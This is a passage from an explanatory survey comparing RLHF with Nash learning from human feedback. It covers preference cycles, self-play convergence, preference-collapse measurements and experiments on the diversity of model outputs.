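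When preferences form a cycle, RLHF and NLHF differ as the theorem suggests. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the starting model gives A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. The fitted rewards are equal, so RLHF with any penalty leaves these probabilities unchanged, while NLHF moves them toward an even split. The table lists the probabilities of A, B and C in that order, and the middle column shows the effect of overestimating C's reward by 0.05.

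| Penalty τ | RLHF, exact rewards | RLHF, small error | NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 / 10 / 10% | 75 / 9 / 15% | 63 / 7 / 30% |
| 0.01 | 80 / 10 / 10% | 5 / 1 / 94% | 34 / 29 / 37% |

With a weak penalty, a negligible error in the reward is enough to make RLHF answer C almost every time.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

Most NLHF methods use self-play, in which a model competes against samples of its own answers. A standard update multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηP(y ≻ π)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Without a penalty, the convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies produced during training, and the final policy can be far from the equilibrium.

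In the two-to-one cycle, suppose a policy starts at 40 percent A, 30 percent B and 30 percent C, and the step size is 10. After nine exact updates, it answers A 89 percent of the time. The ten policies, counting the starting one, average about 39 percent A, 35 percent B and 25 percent C, which is much closer to the even split that solves the game. Every unpenalized update in this cycle moves the policy further from the even split, unless it is already there. When the policy shifts toward C because C beats A, B becomes more attractive because it beats C, and the swings get wider.

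A KL penalty can fix this. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) proved in *RSPO* that, with a suitable penalty and step size, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

Practical methods depart from the game in other ways. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a method designed to approach the NLHF equilibrium. In each round, the model wrote five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o scored them and a stronger model's response from 0 to 6. The researchers kept pairs whose scores differed enough and trained the model on them with the DPO objective.

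Scores can't form a cycle, so this procedure discards any cycle among a prompt's responses before training. Tsai and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't have the exact algorithm's guarantees, partly because it keeps a single checkpoint instead of the average.

Tang and colleagues also draw only five responses per prompt. Even under random rankings, five responses have a winner 84 percent of the time with three labelers and 75 percent with a very large panel. In a training step, one response will therefore usually beat the others in its sample, even if there is no winner among all possible responses.

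Preference models also make mistakes about near-identical answers. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces the degeneration of self-play to preference models that confidently prefer one of two responses with the same meaning. This error can push a policy toward one wording even when people don't care which one it uses. The paper proposes softening the training signal for such pairs and keeping the model's internal representations of different responses apart.

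All prompts share one network, so a change that improves the mixture for one prompt can disturb it for another. Halpern and colleagues describe a severe version of this problem in reward models. A model that must score every response with the same limited set of parameters can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The theorem gives each prompt its own policy, so it doesn't show how such conflicts would be resolved in a shared network.

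Developers also usually stop training before it converges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the collapse of RLHF models only partial. Early stopping preserves some of the starting model's variety under either method, so it too can make a model look diverse for reasons unrelated to Condorcet winners.

### Measurements of preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposed preference matching, introduced the term "preference collapse" for a model that virtually ignores minority preferences. It argues that a KL penalty can cause collapse even when the reward is exactly right. With τ = 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the labelers' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. If the starting model gives one response 99 percent and the other 1 percent, and labelers are evenly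 split, the trained model keeps the same percentages.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers generated two responses to each test prompt. They then used the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to compare the relative probabilities that the trained model and the reward model gave the two responses. With standard RLHF, the divergence was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. A version of preference matching reduced these figures to 1.57 and 0.68.

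The starting Llama model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in response length cause this. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

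This makes the measure a poor guide to diversity. A model can be much more likely to produce one particular text than another and still produce hundreds of different texts, or express several viewpoints. The divergence shows that the model's probabilities don't match the reward model's preferences between exact wordings.

The same experiments show that spreading probability widely isn't always useful. The simplest form of preference matching rewards a model for spreading probability over all possible texts, most of which are meaningless. With OPT-1.3B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, from about 7 to 2,344. The researchers then applied the full reward for variety only to texts that were reasonably likely under the starting model.

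*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies finding that RLHF substantially reduces linguistic diversity despite the KL penalty, and explains that a weaker penalty reduces diversity further. It adds that common tests of quality, such as accuracy and win rate, don't detect the loss. For opinions, Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99 percent of their probability on the dominant view. These results show that narrow outputs are a real problem, but not whether NLHF would avoid it.

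### The three-color experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the predicted mixture directly. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model, for its favorite color among red, blue and green. They created 2,048 training comparisons, each by sampling two colors and an imaginary voter and recording which color that voter preferred. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a method for solving the NLHF game.

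One experiment used the earlier five-labeler example, with red, green and blue in place of A, B and C. The RLHF model almost always answered red, which has the highest Borda score, while the SPO model almost always answered blue, the Condorcet winner. When the researchers removed green from the list, the RLHF model switched to blue and the SPO model kept answering blue.

Another experiment used the standard cycle of three voters and three responses, which were colors. The SPO model gave each color about a third of the time, as the theorem predicts. The RLHF model always gave green.

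A small error in the rewards would produce the RLHF result. With 2,048 random comparisons, the fitted scores of two equally popular colors typically differ by about 0.06. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so the model could move all its probability to the color with the highest score. They note that a penalty or early stopping would lessen the problem, but would also keep the model closer to the pretrained one.

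The two copies differed in more than the training objective. Only the SPO copy had an increased entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability. The researchers also filled 10 percent of its training batches with colors drawn uniformly at random. The SPO copy received the vote shares directly from the data, while the RLHF copy used a learned reward model. The learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of training passes also differed.

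These differences matter most for the cycle. An even split solves the game, but it also maximizes the entropy bonus, so the experiment can't separate these two possible causes of the model's even split. The bonus was evidently weak, since the SPO model still chose blue almost every time when blue was the winner. But near an even split, the three payoffs are almost equal, so even a weak bonus could be enough to keep the model there.

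An unequal cycle would be a better test. For the earlier group of 100 labelers, a model trained with NLHF should give the three responses 29, 14 and 57 percent of the time, and an entropy bonus alone wouldn't produce those frequencies.

### Larger models

The first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues included Nash Rejection Sampling, an algorithm for penalized NLHF. For any policy π, the strongest penalized opponent gives response y′ with probability proportional to ρ(y′) e^(−P(π ≻ y′)/τ). The algorithm approximates this opponent by drawing responses from the starting model and rejecting some of them. It then trains the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

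The acceptance rule in the paper is reversed. As printed, it keeps y′ with probability 1 − e^(−P(π ≻ y′)/τ), which favors responses that do poorly against the policy. The probability should be e^(−P(π ≻ y′)/τ), so that stronger responses are kept more often. When τ is small, the printed rule accepts almost every response, so the opponent is close to the starting model. If the code follows the printed rule, the training doesn't solve the intended game.

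The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts and tested it on 512 others. The resulting Nash model won 60.55 percent of comparisons with the original model, and a model trained with standard RLHF won 57.4 percent. When the two trained models were compared directly, the Nash model won 49.0 percent. They were therefore about equally good by this measure, which used the same reward model as the training.

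A win rate measures preference, so a model that always gave one excellent answer to each prompt could score very well. The experiment also couldn't have tested the mixing theorem, because its preference model followed Bradley-Terry, which guarantees a winning response unless the top scores tie.

Tang and colleagues did measure variety. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds of self-play, with and without penalties, then generated 16 responses to each test prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of the responses overlaps. A lower score means more varied wording. The win rates in the table are against a fixed reference model and are adjusted for length.

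| Penalty | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
| Reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| Chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

Reverse KL is the usual KL penalty, and the other two penalties measure distance from the starting model differently. Without a penalty, responses became slightly more alike from the first round to the third. With each penalty they became more varied, most of all with reverse KL. Tang and colleagues suggest this happened because the starting model had several distinct kinds of likely answer, and the penalty helped preserve them.

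These results don't support the idea that pairwise training keeps outputs diverse without explicit regularization, but the evidence against it is limited. Self-BLEU increased by only 0.007 without a penalty, and the comparison doesn't include the untrained model or one trained with RLHF. Self-BLEU also measures overlap in wording, so 16 paraphrases of the same advice could score as diverse.

Tang and colleagues also used synthetic data to show that unpenalized self-play can settle on one response when several are equally good. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes no ties. When all responses tie, the game does not correct a model that has drifted toward one answer by chance.

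The way a model generates text can also hide a mixture. Tsai and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always picks the most likely next token. They found large gains in preference, with Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rising from 31.7 to 45.3 percent after three rounds. But at that temperature, even a model that had learned a perfect mixture would give nearly the same response every time.

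A limited search found no study that trained NLHF and RLHF models on the same human comparisons, with equally strong penalties, and compared the diversity of their outputs. The original NLHF experiments came close. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, those experiments used a shared set of human judgments about summaries, and the NLHF model outperformed the RLHF baseline. The measure was again which summary a judge preferred, not how diverse the summaries were.
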